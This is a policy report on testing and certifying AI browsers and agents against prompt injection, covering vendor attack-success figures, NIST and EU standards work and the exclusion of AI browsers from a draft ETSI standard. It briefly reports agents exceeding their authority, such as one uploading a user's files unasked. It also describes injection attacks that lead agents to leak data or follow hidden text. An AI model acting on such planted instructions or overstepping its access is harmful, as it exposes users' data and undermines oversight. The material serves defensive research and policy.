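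Anthropic's testers had also developed these attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then reused them. Anthropic warns elsewhere in the card that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security. The zero is good evidence that auto mode stops attacks of this kind, but not that it would stop an attacker who had studied it.

The coding results show how much the attacker matters. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of its automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios, and the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 rose from 9.26% to 56.87%. Claude Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker, at 2.68%, but much worse against the stronger one, at 90.93%. With a pass mark of 5%, Opus 5 would have passed the first test, and both models would have failed the second. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker unrealistically well informed, since it practised on the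 test scenarios, but still uses it as a stress test.

The two results on Gray Swan's collected attacks seem easier to compare. The sets were almost the same size, at 1,804 and 1,810 attacks, and both companies allowed 15 attempts. But the sets weren't identical, and OpenAI tested with safeguards while Anthropic left out those specific to prompt injection. Anthropic also reports results only for models that the competitors hadn't targeted, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than others. This makes comparisons between models fairer but excludes the tailored attacks that a determined attacker would use. The gap between 1.0% and 8.5% is probably too large for these differences to explain fully, but the results cover coding, tools and computer use in general, not the companies' browsers.

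Scores also change when the tester updates the attacks. In July, The Decoder reported attack success rates over 15 attempts of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8% and 6.5% for the same models, after Gray Swan added attacks and Anthropic changed some of the test conditions. VentureBeat reported a 31.5% success rate for browser attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards, from a May test with 129 scenarios. The much lower figure for Fable 5.1 comes from a different set of scenarios, so comparing the two doesn't show how much of the improvement is real.

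In OpenAI's internal test, hostile instructions hidden in outside content succeeded against GPT-6 Astra 0.21% of the time, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such percentages describe OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product. OpenAI has also retired two older tests because recent models pass them almost every time. Retiring them is sensible, but it interrupts the record that a buyer or regulator would need to follow progress over several years.

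### What a certificate would cover

A certificate normally names a product and a version. Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September and announced the model's successor on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A three-month assessment of Fable 5.1 begun on 1 September would have ended after Anthropic had replaced it. The contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the new model has its own system card, with its own section on prompt injection.

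The version name doesn't always identify the model that answers the user. When a filter for dangerous cybersecurity or biology requests stops Fable 5.1 from answering, an older Claude model can answer instead. In the first coding test, an older model answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. In the browser test without safeguards, 21 of the 29 successful attacks came in sessions that had switched to an older model.

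All of the stronger coding attacker's successes came through the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. By the rule of three, that would mean an attack success rate below about 0.1% for Fable 5.1. But the filter decided which requests Fable 5.1 answered, so it may have received attacks that were easier to resist. Either way, Anthropic could make its agents more or less secure just by adjusting a filter meant for another purpose.

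A certificate would therefore have to record the whole configuration: the main model and any substitutes, the filters, the standing instructions, the tools and the settings. Even specialists can get these details wrong. Gray Swan found that the model had reasoned before answering in some runs labelled "without thinking", because the default setting in Anthropic's programming interface had changed. OpenAI notes that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, so one product name can cover several versions.

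One response is to retest the agent after every important change. A standard could require a full test for a new model, a new tool or a weaker confirmation rule, and a shorter automated test for a change to the wording of the agent's instructions. Automated attackers make repeated testing practical, but if the attacks stay the same, makers will learn to pass the tests, so the laboratory would have to keep some attacks secret and replace them regularly.

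A certification scheme would also have to count failed submissions. An agent with a true attack success rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-trial test by luck. A maker that submitted twenty equally weak versions would have nearly a two-in-three chance of getting at least one certified.

Another response is to keep testing products while people are using them. Gray Swan now repeats its competition, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds up to August. The report also describes a three-week bug bounty, which pays people for finding successful attacks on the deployed versions of agents. A certificate based on such testing would work more like a place in a browser's root store, which the holder keeps only while it meets the conditions. The maker might have to fix each confirmed attack within a set time and publish the result. Continued testing would find problems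 that a laboratory missed, though sometimes only after criminals had found them too. Since AI companies sponsor these contests, a certifier would also need to control the rules and the data.

Certifying the architecture avoids much of the problem of changing models. A tester could replace the model with one that obeys the attacker, then check whether the surrounding code still blocks transfers between sites, visits to sites outside the task and unapproved payments. If it does, a new model shouldn't invalidate the result, because the code has already passed with a model working for the attacker. The maker would still have to rerun the checks whenever it changed the surrounding code, but browser makers already run thousands of such automatic tests. Dziemian and colleagues also call for defences at this level, partly because one family of attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

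This approach can cover only what the code decides. SOPGuard, for instance, relies on a model to label text, and that step needs a statistical test. Many harmful actions also break no rule about origins. The assistant that marked the deadline email as read acted only within the user's mailbox and used a function it was supposed to have, so no check on where data goes would stop that attack. Users would not tolerate having to confirm every time an agent marked an email as read.

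A useful certificate would therefore need two parts. The first could list the actions that the software blocks whatever the model does, and would remain valid until the relevant code changed. The second could give a named attacker's success rate against a particular configuration on a particular date, with the number of attempts and the safeguards in use, and would expire within months. None of these tests can support a single label of "secure against prompt injection", including on private certificates that rely on them.

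## Which standards and guidelines for agents exist or are being drafted?

A certifier needs published requirements to test a product against. Standards bodies and governments have written a good deal about agents since the start of 2026, but most of it covers how an agent proves who it works for, what it may access and how a company should manage its risks. Much less covers how an agent should handle a hostile web page. Nearly all of this guidance is voluntary, and some of the most relevant parts are still only planned.

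### NIST's programme for agents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US agency that develops measurement methods and security guidance. It isn't a regulator, so it can't punish a company for ignoring its guidelines, although federal agencies must follow some of them. CAISI, which took part in the Gray Swan competition, is a centre within NIST.

In January 2026 CAISI published a request for information on the security of agents. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) reported that the replies would inform voluntary guidelines and ways of measuring and improving agents' security. NIST followed with a wider programme on 17 February. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* states that the programme aims for people to adopt agents with confidence, and for agents to act securely for their users and work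 with each other.

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three lines of work. NIST looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines to help industry fill them. It tries to remove obstacles to open protocols for agents, while the National Science Foundation invests in their development. It also researches agent identity and develops security tests, partly so that consumers can compare products. Such tests could be valuable for AI browsers because one body would choose the attacks for every product, instead of each maker choosing its own. NIST gave no date for the tests when it launched the initiative.

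Many of the replies to CAISI's request asked for things a tester could check. The Technology Policy Institute (2026), a think tank, found that the most frequent requests included security controls specific to agents and a layer of ordinary code that enforces rules whatever the model does. Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents. Researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to support the higher figure.

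Newer NIST documents use "super intelligence", or SI, for what older ones call AI. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to change the term, so the new name doesn't mean the guidance covers only superhuman systems. CAISI has also been renamed CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### Proving who an agent works for

NIST has published most on agents' identity. In February Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products. The project would apply existing identity standards to agents in five areas:

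- identifying agents, so that a company's systems can tell them from people
- deciding what each agent may do
- linking an agent to the user it acts for
- recording its actions
- tracking where its instructions and data came from

The last area resembles the labels in SOPGuard, but so far it is only a topic to explore. Booth and colleagues also ask the public which controls prevent prompt injection and which limit the harm after an injection succeeds. These questions are not draft requirements.

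The project would start with agents that companies run on systems they control, such as staff assistants and coding agents. Booth and colleagues leave agents for individuals and the general public to possible later phases, so the first phase would not cover someone who uses an AI browser at home to shop or read email.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). By mid-November, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the centre had published a summary of the comments and an online collection of resources, and was accepting feedback with no deadline. It had not yet drafted a project description. The centre plans to produce a guide to building a secure system, which could help developers but wouldn't give certifiers a list of pass-or-fail requirements.

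NIST has also begun a series of blog posts for the project. In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* warned against the already common habit of giving an agent one's own password. The service then can't distinguish the agent's actions from the person's, and the agent can do anything the person can. NIST recommends building on existing standards, above all OAuth 2.0, which many apps already use to get limited access to an account.

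Suppose a user wants an agent to find a free afternoon in her online calendar. With OAuth, this works in four steps:

1. The agent's software sends her to the calendar provider's own sign-in page.
2. She signs in there and approves a limited request, such as reading the calendar but not changing it.
3. The provider gives the software an access token, a piece of data that stands for that permission.
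4. The software sends the token with each request, and the calendar service refuses anything the token doesn't cover.

The agent never receives her password, and the provider can cancel the token without affecting her own login. Several newer standards narrow this kind of permission or make it harder to steal. The table lists the ones NIST discusses, each of which could be the basis for a test.

| Standard | What it adds | What a tester could try |
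|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) | The token works only with a secret key that the software holds | Using a copied token without the key |
| Rich Authorization Requests | The permission can be as exact as one payment of £89 to one shop | Paying £90 |
| Transaction Tokens | When one agent passes work to another, the limits on the first should carry over | Asking the second agent to do more than the first could |
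| AuthZEN | Software can ask a separate rule-checking service whether to allow an action | Attempting an action that the rules forbid |
| SPIFFE | Each running program gets its own cryptographic identity | Connecting under another program's identity |

These are yes-or-no tests, like the origin comparison in an ordinary browser. They check whether the agent has permission, but not why it is acting. An agent fooled by hidden text still presents a valid token. A read-only token would stop an attacker from deleting the user's appointments, but not from making the agent read them and post them on another site. A reader commenting on NIST's post similarly argues that each authorisation can be valid while the agent drifts away from what the user originally approved.

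Most AI browsers also don't work this way. An agent that clicks through a website in the user's signed-in browser uses the browser's cookies, which give it all the user's rights on that site. NIST accepts that consumer products are harder, because a company has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is at an early stage.

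NIST is also wary of relying on people to approve each step. It compares this to an attack in which criminals send someone so many sign-in prompts that the person eventually accepts one, and acknowledges there may be no standard for how often an agent should ask. It points to work by AI companies on letting users approve a plan in advance. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that users reject plans far more often than single permission requests, but no NIST document requires plan approval yet.

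In October a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed these warnings with design principles. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalized related guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. They cover how to issue, verify and cancel tokens (Jadhav, 2026), and are meant for federal agencies and cloud providers. An assessor could check compliance with much of this guidance, but it would help only with agents that use tokens.

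Industry groups are also working on this subject. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), which reached version 1.0 in March, offers guidance for people who design identity and access systems for agents. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used sign-in standard, told NIST that users and agents expect finer-grained permissions than current identity systems can deliver. A rule requiring very narrow permissions might therefore be hard for many websites to support.

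### Security controls for organisations

The NIST work closest to an auditable standard for agents is a planned set of overlays for SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and explains how they apply to a particular technology. US federal agencies have to apply controls from the catalogue to their systems, and assessors already have procedures for checking them.

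NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* lists five planned overlays, which cover single agents, several agents working together, AI assistants, predictive AI and the developers of AI systems. The single-agent overlay could, for example, extend the existing least-privilege control by requiring that an agent lose access to an account when its task ends. An assessor could test that requirement on a real system.

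NIST had planned to publish a first draft early in the US fiscal year that began in October 2025, but in January 2026 it published only an annotated outline for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies things and doesn't act for a user. The project page, last updated on 20 October 2026, lists no draft of either agent overlay.

NIST (2026) assumes that an organisation using the overlay has already put in place the catalogue's controls for systems of moderate importance, though it asks for comments on that assumption. A federal agency may have done so, but a small company that sells an AI browser extension probably hasn't, so the overlay would be less useful to it. Organisations may also adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like, but agencies could make the overlay binding on their suppliers by requiring it in contracts.

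### Agents that misbehave, and a common vocabulary

In October 2026, a month after OpenAI began publishing cases of agents exceeding their authority, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) jointly issued advice on handling such incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to those that deploy them.

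The ten practices are voluntary, and several match the candidate requirements for AI browsers. Developers should give an agent only the access its task needs. Where possible, they should limit its network access to a strict list of permitted destinations and send that traffic through a monitored gateway. They should be able to block or shut down an agent quickly, and should test their controls before relying on them. Other practices cover keeping evidence, contacting the people affected and notifying the government.

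A tester could easily check whether an agent can reach an unlisted destination, or whether the shutdown works. But the words "where possible" allow exceptions, and an AI browser that has to work on any website can't keep to a short, fixed list. Chrome applies the same idea more realistically by using a separate list of sites for each task.

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's rules or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act that way. According to a footnote, actions that result from a prompt injection count as instructed, so they can't be the primary cause of a control incident. The definition would probably cover the OpenAI agent that uploaded files to create a source, but it would not cover the agent that followed a hostile Instagram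 message in Trail of Bits' test.

The Instagram theft would probably count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which NIST defines more broadly as something that endangers information or systems without lawful authority. A company that discovers its agent has sent a customer's file to a stranger may not know whether a hidden sentence caused this, so it would have to start investigating before it knew which kind of incident it was dealing with. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Anthropic and Microsoft had both told NIST that existing definitions of an incident don't suit an agent that causes harm while using access it was supposed to have. The new definition addresses part of that complaint.

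NIST is also revising its vocabulary for attacks on AI. The draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), published on 9 November, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which they happen. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on agents and includes a new index of attacks against them. Comments are open until 18 December.

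A classification would make test results easier to compare, although it sets no requirements for products to meet. If laboratories used the same terms for what an attacker knows, a buyer could easily see that Anthropic's two coding results for Fable 5.1 involved different kinds of attacker. The draft is meant to inform later standards, which could specify the attacker in those terms.

### Baseline standards for AI

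Other bodies have finished standards that apply to AI in general, including agents. In January 2026, ETSI announced EN 304 223, a European standard that sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. It is based on a voluntary code of practice that the British government published a year earlier. Both contain thirteen principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal, with more detailed provisions under each. EN 304 223 is separate from the browser standard that ETSI is drafting for EU product law.

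Developers and operators who follow EN 304 223 have to assess threats, test a system's security before release, keep records of system and user actions, and give the system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. The permissions requirement resembles the rule on accounts in the candidate list, but it doesn't define how much access is too much. A browser agent's function is to use whatever site the user asks for, so a maker could argue that it needs every login in the browser. A tester can still check that the maker has assessed the risk.

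The testing rule in EN 304 223 has the same problem. It requires a maker to test the system but doesn't list prompt injections to try or set an attack success rate at which the product fails, so two makers could both comply after running very different tests. The standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to it, and the British code is also still voluntary.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard. An organisation that follows it sets a policy for its use of AI, assesses the risks and the effects on people, assigns responsibilities, checks its own work and corrects problems. It also reviews a list of controls and explains which ones it applies. Independent bodies can audit and certify the organisation. Few other documents on AI have a working certification system.

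An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, like an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, covers the organisation's management and not its products. An auditor might ask a browser maker for its assessment of prompt injection, evidence that someone reviewed it, and a record of what the company did next. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to keep checking and improving its work, which could support continued testing, but a product test would have to come from elsewhere.

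Singapore went further in January 2026, when its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework specifically for agentic AI. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data from the start, keep people accountable for what it does, and decide which actions need human approval, such as irreversible ones. It also warns that people who supervise a usually reliable system tend to trust it too much. The framework is voluntary. Because each organisation chooses its own approval points, a tester could check whether a product follows those choices but not whether they were strict enough.

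### The web's own standards bodies

W3C recognises that agents weaken the protections it helped create. Le Hegaret writes that prompt injection and misaligned agents undermine the same-origin protections the web relies on, and that users may not meaningfully agree to what an agent does. He argues that W3C should be where browser makers, AI companies and websites work out how browsers and agents share responsibility for consent, delegation and liability.

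Le Hegaret finished the paper on 20 October 2026 for TPAC, W3C's main annual meeting, where its group on the web and AI had scheduled a session about the paper for 29 October. He proposes that W3C write requirements for agents alongside requirements for users, and he suggests actions for its security and privacy groups. W3C asked for comments on these early recommendations, which are not binding and give testers nothing to check yet. As with CORS, a future W3C rule on agents might well begin by describing what Chrome or another browser already does.

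WebMCP is a more typical W3C proposal. Engineers from Google and Microsoft developed it in a W3C community group, which can publish drafts but not official W3C standards. It lets a website offer an agent a list of functions. On an airline's site, for example, the agent could call a function named "search flights" with two cities and a date instead of finding the right boxes and buttons. A browser could show the user which function the agent is about to call, which would be clearer than asking "Click Continue?", and a shared test could check that browsers do this.

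Agents that use WebMCP are still exposed to hostile text, because the website writes the function descriptions they have to read. A dishonest site could offer a function called "check price" that places an order, or put an instruction to the agent in the description. The function's result may also contain text from strangers, such as product reviews. A standard could require browsers to treat function names, descriptions and results as untrusted, but the model would still read them.

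The Internet Engineering Task Force is working on how an agent can identify itself to a website. In 2025 it set up a working group called Web Bot Auth. The group's proposals use RFC 9421, an existing standard for signing web requests. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a known address. The agent signs each request with the matching private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. A shop could then verify that a request came from, say, OpenAI's cloud browser and not from a program pretending to be it.

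A signature is easy to test because it is either valid or not. It proves which company operates the agent, but not that a user approved the purchase. Signing also works better for agents on the operator's servers than for agents in a person's browser. If a company put the same private key in every copy of its browser extension, someone could extract the key and use it to sign other requests. The browser would also have to distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's to sign only the agent's requests.

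### Rules for connecting tools

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, the common way to connect agents to tools, in 2024 and gave it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. Booth and colleagues note that the protocol relies mainly on OAuth to authorise an agent's access, so an agent would connect to a calendar tool roughly as in the calendar example.

The November 2025 version of the protocol has strict rules for tool suppliers that use its authorisation system. A tool's server must check that a token was issued for that server, and it must not pass the token on to another service. Without these rules, a careless weather tool might accept a token that the user had granted for her email, or send it to another service that would accept it. A tester could check the first rule by presenting a token meant for another server and seeing whether the tool refuses it.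 But authorisation is optional in the protocol, and tools that run on the user's own computer usually get their credentials in other ways.

The protocol is less strict about what the agent does with its tools. It recommends that a person be able to refuse a tool call, and it warns developers not to trust a tool's description of what it does unless they trust the supplier. Yan had trouble sorting ordinary tools by their effects, which suggests why that warning is needed even when suppliers are honest. Tools can also send the user questions through the agent. NIST points out that this could be used to obtain passwords, and that the protocol warns against using it to request sensitive information.

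An AI browser can work without following these rules, because it can operate a website without any tool or token. The rules matter more for desktop and coding agents, and for browser agents that also connect to outside services.

### OWASP's list of risks

OWASP is a non-profit organisation whose list of the ten main risks to web applications has long been used by developers as an informal checklist. In December 2025 it published a similar list for agentic applications. The first risk is "agent goal hijack", which includes prompt injection. Others include tool misuse, abuse of an agent's identity and privileges, memory poisoning, and attacks that exploit people's trust in an agent.

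The OWASP list covers more of the problems with AI browsers than most of the official documents do. It includes cases where a phishing page plants a false telephone number in an agent's memory or a user approves a misleading prompt. OWASP gives examples of each risk and recommends ways to reduce it.

The recommendations in the OWASP Top 10 are voluntary for developers. A security firm can use the list to plan a test, but two firms could choose different attacks and reach different results for the same product. A claim that an AI browser has been "tested against the OWASP Top 10" means little without details of the attacks, the number of attempts and the results. The list still has some influence. According to the Technology Policy Institute, replies to CAISI's request cited it alongside NIST publications and ISO/IEC 42001.

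### How much of the candidate list these documents cover

The table compares these documents with the candidate requirements for agents. "Testable rule" means a document contains a requirement exact enough for a product to fail, even if no one has to follow it. "Advice" covers recommendations and rules that leave the maker to decide what is enough.

Testable rules exist mainly where agents use older technology, such as access tokens, logs and signed requests. The requirements that would replace the same-origin policy for agents have the least support. Two of them, the origin check and the limits on what a page element can make an agent do, come from research published in 2026, so it isn't surprising that standards bodies haven't adopted them. A rule giving people a way to see and delete what an agent remembers is also missing, even though it would be easy to write and people have needed it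 for as long as agents have had memories.

| Candidate requirement | Coverage | Closest existing text | What is missing for AI browsers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare origins before sending data to a site | Nothing | Booth and colleagues list tracking of data sources as a topic to explore | Any rule about moving data between sites |
| Limit each task to a list of origins and hide the rest | Advice | NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a list of permitted network destinations where possible | A list for each task, and hiding other sites from the model |
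| Have a component that doesn't read untrusted content approve each action | Nothing | AuthZEN defines how software can ask a separate service for a decision | A duty to use such a component and keep hostile text away from it |
| Reject actions that a page element doesn't support, and ask before acting on third-party content | Nothing | WebMCP lets a site list the functions it offers | Any rule for ordinary pages |
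| Start signed out and use only the accounts the user chooses, for as long as needed | Testable rule for tokens, advice otherwise | OAuth and the Model Context Protocol's token checks | Limits on an agent that uses the browser's cookies |
| Show the details of a payment, message or deletion and wait for approval | Advice | Singapore's framework and the Model Context Protocol | The contents of the prompt, and a window the agent can't alter |
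| Store each memory with its source and let the user view and delete it | Advice | OWASP's entry on memory poisoning | A duty to record sources and give users control |
| Log each action, its effect and who approved it | Testable rule in part | EN 304 223 requires records of system and user actions | A record of whether a person or a program gave approval |
| Identify the agent to websites in a form they can verify | Testable format, but no duty to use it | RFC 9421 and the Web Bot Auth proposals | A method for agents in a user's own browser |
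| Provide a stop control that works without the model's cooperation | Advice | NIST, NSA and CISA recommend ways to block or shut down an agent quickly | A control in the user's hands, and a time limit for it to work |
| Don't follow instructions in untrusted content | Advice | OWASP's list, and the general duty to test in EN 304 223 | A set of attacks, a number of attempts and a pass mark |

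## Does EU product security law cover AI browsers?

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law passed in 2024, covers AI browsers. From 11 December 2027, anyone who supplies one in the EU will have to meet the Act's security requirements. National authorities will be able to fine makers that break the Act and take their products off the market. But the standard meant to show browser makers how to comply leaves out browsers with AI agents. Unless that changes, most makers of AI browsers will need approval from an outside assessor, who will have no agreed tests for the agent.

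### What the Act requires

The Act covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or a network and that a business supplies in the EU, even for free. A free browser from an American company is therefore covered if it is supplied there. The maker has to assess the product's security risks, build it to meet the Act's essential requirements, and fix vulnerabilities for a support period that normally lasts at least five years.

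The essential requirements are broad because they have to suit baby monitors as well as browsers. ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for web browsers* (2026), an April draft of the browser standard, quotes them in an annex. The table lists the requirements that matter most for agents, with an example of how each might apply.

| Essential requirement | What it might mean for an AI browser |
|---|---|
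| No known exploitable vulnerabilities when the product goes on sale | The maker blocks or contains attacks that it knows work |
| Protection from unauthorised access | A hostile page can't send tasks to the agent |
| Confidentiality of data | Order details from one site don't end up on another |
| Integrity of data and commands | Text on a page can't replace the user's instructions |
| Processing only the data the product needs | The agent reads only the sites its task requires |
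| Reducing the impact of incidents | A fooled agent can reach few accounts |
| Recording relevant activity, with an opt-out for the user | The browser logs what the agent did |
| Permanent removal of all data and settings | The user can erase the agent's memory |

The integrity requirement comes closest to a legal rule against prompt injection, because it requires products to protect commands from any manipulation the user hasn't authorised. The removal requirement partly fills a gap in the voluntary documents, none of which obliges makers to let people delete what an agent remembers. But the Act requires an "appropriate" level of security based on the risks, without setting an attack success rate at which a browser fails. It leaves the details to standards.

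### Reporting attacks since September 2026

The Act's reporting rules already apply. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, including in products sold before that date. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a shared online platform. *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (The Brussels Times, 2026) sets out the deadlines.

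Suppose criminals copy Trail of Bits' attack by sending hostile direct messages on Instagram, and a browser maker learns that its agent has sent them a customer's data. The company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning this and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Once it has a fix or another remedy, it has 14 days to file a final report. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month.

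Trail of Bits' test would not have triggered this duty, because the Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. The planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web would not trigger it either, unless one had worked against the maker's product.

A maker's obligations are less clear when an agent exceeds its authority and no attacker is involved. If an agent uploads a user's files without asking, no one has exploited a vulnerability, so the maker would have to decide whether the upload was a severe incident. That depends on how it affects the product's ability to protect important data or functions. An upload of confidential files might qualify.

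The reports could supply some of the missing evidence about real attacks on AI browsers. They aren't automatically public, but the Act requires ENISA to report on trends every two years.

### When the other duties start

The Cyber Resilience Act's main obligations are still due to apply from 11 December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* confirmed this date in July 2026, and *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a September 2026 summary by the law firm Orrick, also gives it.

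A product already on the market by then is exempt from the main requirements until its maker substantially modifies it, which broadly means changing it in a way that affects its compliance or its purpose. Adding an agent to an ordinary browser would probably count. Browsers change so often that few makers could rely on this exemption for long.

### Who may assess a browser

Makers of most products may assess compliance themselves. They write technical documentation, declare that the product complies and attach the CE mark. The Act has stricter rules for products it calls "important" or "critical". Browsers are in class I, the less strictly regulated of the two classes of important products.

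Article 32, which Springlex (2024) reproduces in an unofficial copy, limits self-assessment for class I. A maker can rely on its own assessment only if it fully applies one of three things:

- a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal
- a common specification, which the Commission adopts itself
- a suitable European cybersecurity certification scheme

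If a maker follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Without one of these three, the maker has to go to a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state.

The Act offers two ways to do this. Under modules B and C, the notified body examines and certifies the product's design, and the maker then ensures that what it supplies matches that design. Under module H, the notified body approves and monitors the maker's whole system for designing, producing and maintaining the product.

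Module H may suit AI browsers better than modules B and C, which require the maker to get further approval for any change that could affect compliance, because AI companies replace their models every few months. But according to the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group* (2026), experts at the June meeting still had questions about how module H would work in practice, and most applications were expected under module B.

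### How the draft standard came to exclude AI browsers

In November 2025 the Commission adopted Implementing Regulation 2025/2392, which describes each category of important and critical products. Its description of browsers includes "browsers with AI agent integration". ETSI's draft browser standard, EN 304 617, quotes that description at the start of its scope. The standard's treatment of agents changed across four drafts from 2026.

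| Draft | Treatment of browsers with AI agents |
|---|---|
| Version 0.1.1, 4 April | The scope includes them, but an annex lists them among products with risks the standard doesn't address |
| Version 0.2.0, 3 July | The scope includes them, and a general requirement covers novel features |
| Version 0.2.3, 15 July | The scope excludes them |
| Version 1.0.0, August | The scope excludes them |

The April annex lists two risks that the draft doesn't address: leaks of information to and between websites, and actions the user didn't want. It explains that a harmonised standard should offer solutions within the generally acknowledged state of the art, not in areas still changing rapidly. It also says that the maker of a product left out of the standard still has a legal duty to assess the risks.

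By 3 July ETSI had dropped the annex. The new draft required any product with novel features to have security properties that reduce their risks, possibly by applying other harmonised standards. The maker of an AI browser could have used this standard, but a tester would have had little guidance on how much protection was enough.

Twelve days later, a new sentence in the draft's scope excluded browsers with AI agents. ETSI gave no reason there, and the August version repeats the sentence without one. The explanation in the April annex is the most likely reason.

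That explanation is reasonable for methods such as SOPGuard and INTACT, which were still research prototypes in 2026. It is less convincing for activity logs, separate logins and stop buttons, which are not new. ETSI could have included requirements for these and left the harder problems to each maker's risk assessment.

The exclusion may not be final. ETSI sent the browser draft and 16 others to 41 member organisations for comment over the summer. The browser draft was open for comment in Lithuania from 26 August to 27 October. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support Cyber Resilience Act* reported that the final versions were expected by December 2026. ETSI does not appear to have announced the result of the browser draft's enquiry and vote by early December.

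An approved standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. No standard for the Act had been cited by 17 August, according to cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), an independent guide. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announced a standard on general security principles in November, with detailed standards for individual products still to come.

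The maker of an ordinary browser will also need more than EN 304 617 to self-assess. The August draft covers the product's properties but not how the maker handles vulnerabilities. A separate standard covers that, and it was still unfinished in June.

### W3C's undelivered comments

W3C members had asked about agents before the exclusion appeared. At a March 2026 session recorded in W3C's *Proposal for Foundational Structural Re-Alignment of EN 304-617* (2026), one participant asked whether the definition of a browser included agentic software, and another pointed to the legal description, which names browsers with AI agents. W3C had some influence on the draft, since the 3 July version based its browser architecture diagram on a W3C threat model.

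On 16 June, W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which published *User Agents*, was asked to review the draft within two to four weeks. The minutes in W3C's *Other Spec Review* (2026) show that members found the draft too long to review in that time. One member said the drafters had been asked to use W3C's definition of a user agent and had chosen not to.

The text also kept changing. On 22 July a participant told the group that a version dated 6 July was the final one to review. On 30 July another participant wrote that the 15 July version had just passed ETSI's consensus stage after many last-minute changes, so the reviewers may have spent part of July reading a draft that still included AI browsers.

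The group had comments ready to send by 21 September. In October a member reported being unable to post them through ETSI's site, and on 25 November the group closed its review without submitting them. It asked people involved in the standard to pass the comments on.

The group may have been using the wrong route, because in April ETSI had told contributors to send comments on the first edition to their national standards bodies from 16 April. The published minutes don't mention the exclusion of AI browsers, so the comments might not have changed it even if ETSI had received them.

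### A commercial AI browser and an agent that isn't one

Perplexity's Comet is a browser with an AI agent, so it belongs in class I. If the Commission cites EN 304 617 with the current exclusion, the standard will cover ordinary browsers but not Comet. Perplexity would then need a notified body to assess Comet, unless a common specification, a certification scheme or another harmonised standard covered it. The Commission has also asked for general standards on the Act's technical requirements, which might eventually allow self-assessment.

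Perplexity could still use the draft's tests for certificates, sandboxing and the same-origin policy, and a notified body would probably accept the results as evidence. But Perplexity and the notified body would have to work out the tests for the agent themselves, so two notified bodies could approve products after very different tests. The European Commission plans to set up a group to help notified bodies interpret the Act consistently, but only once those bodies are operating.

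The exclusion could affect far more people than Comet's users. Chrome, the world's most widely used browser, has an agent that can act on websites, so it may not qualify for the browser standard. Whether Edge qualifies is less clear. The April draft described agents that act autonomously, for example by submitting forms, and Edge's assistant couldn't type into pages when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it. The scope in the August draft refers only to "AI agent integration", so a strict reading might exclude Edge too.

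A coding agent such as Claude Code isn't a browser and doesn't appear to fit any other category of important product. Anthropic could therefore assess it without a notified body, even though the agent reads untrusted text and can control Chrome.

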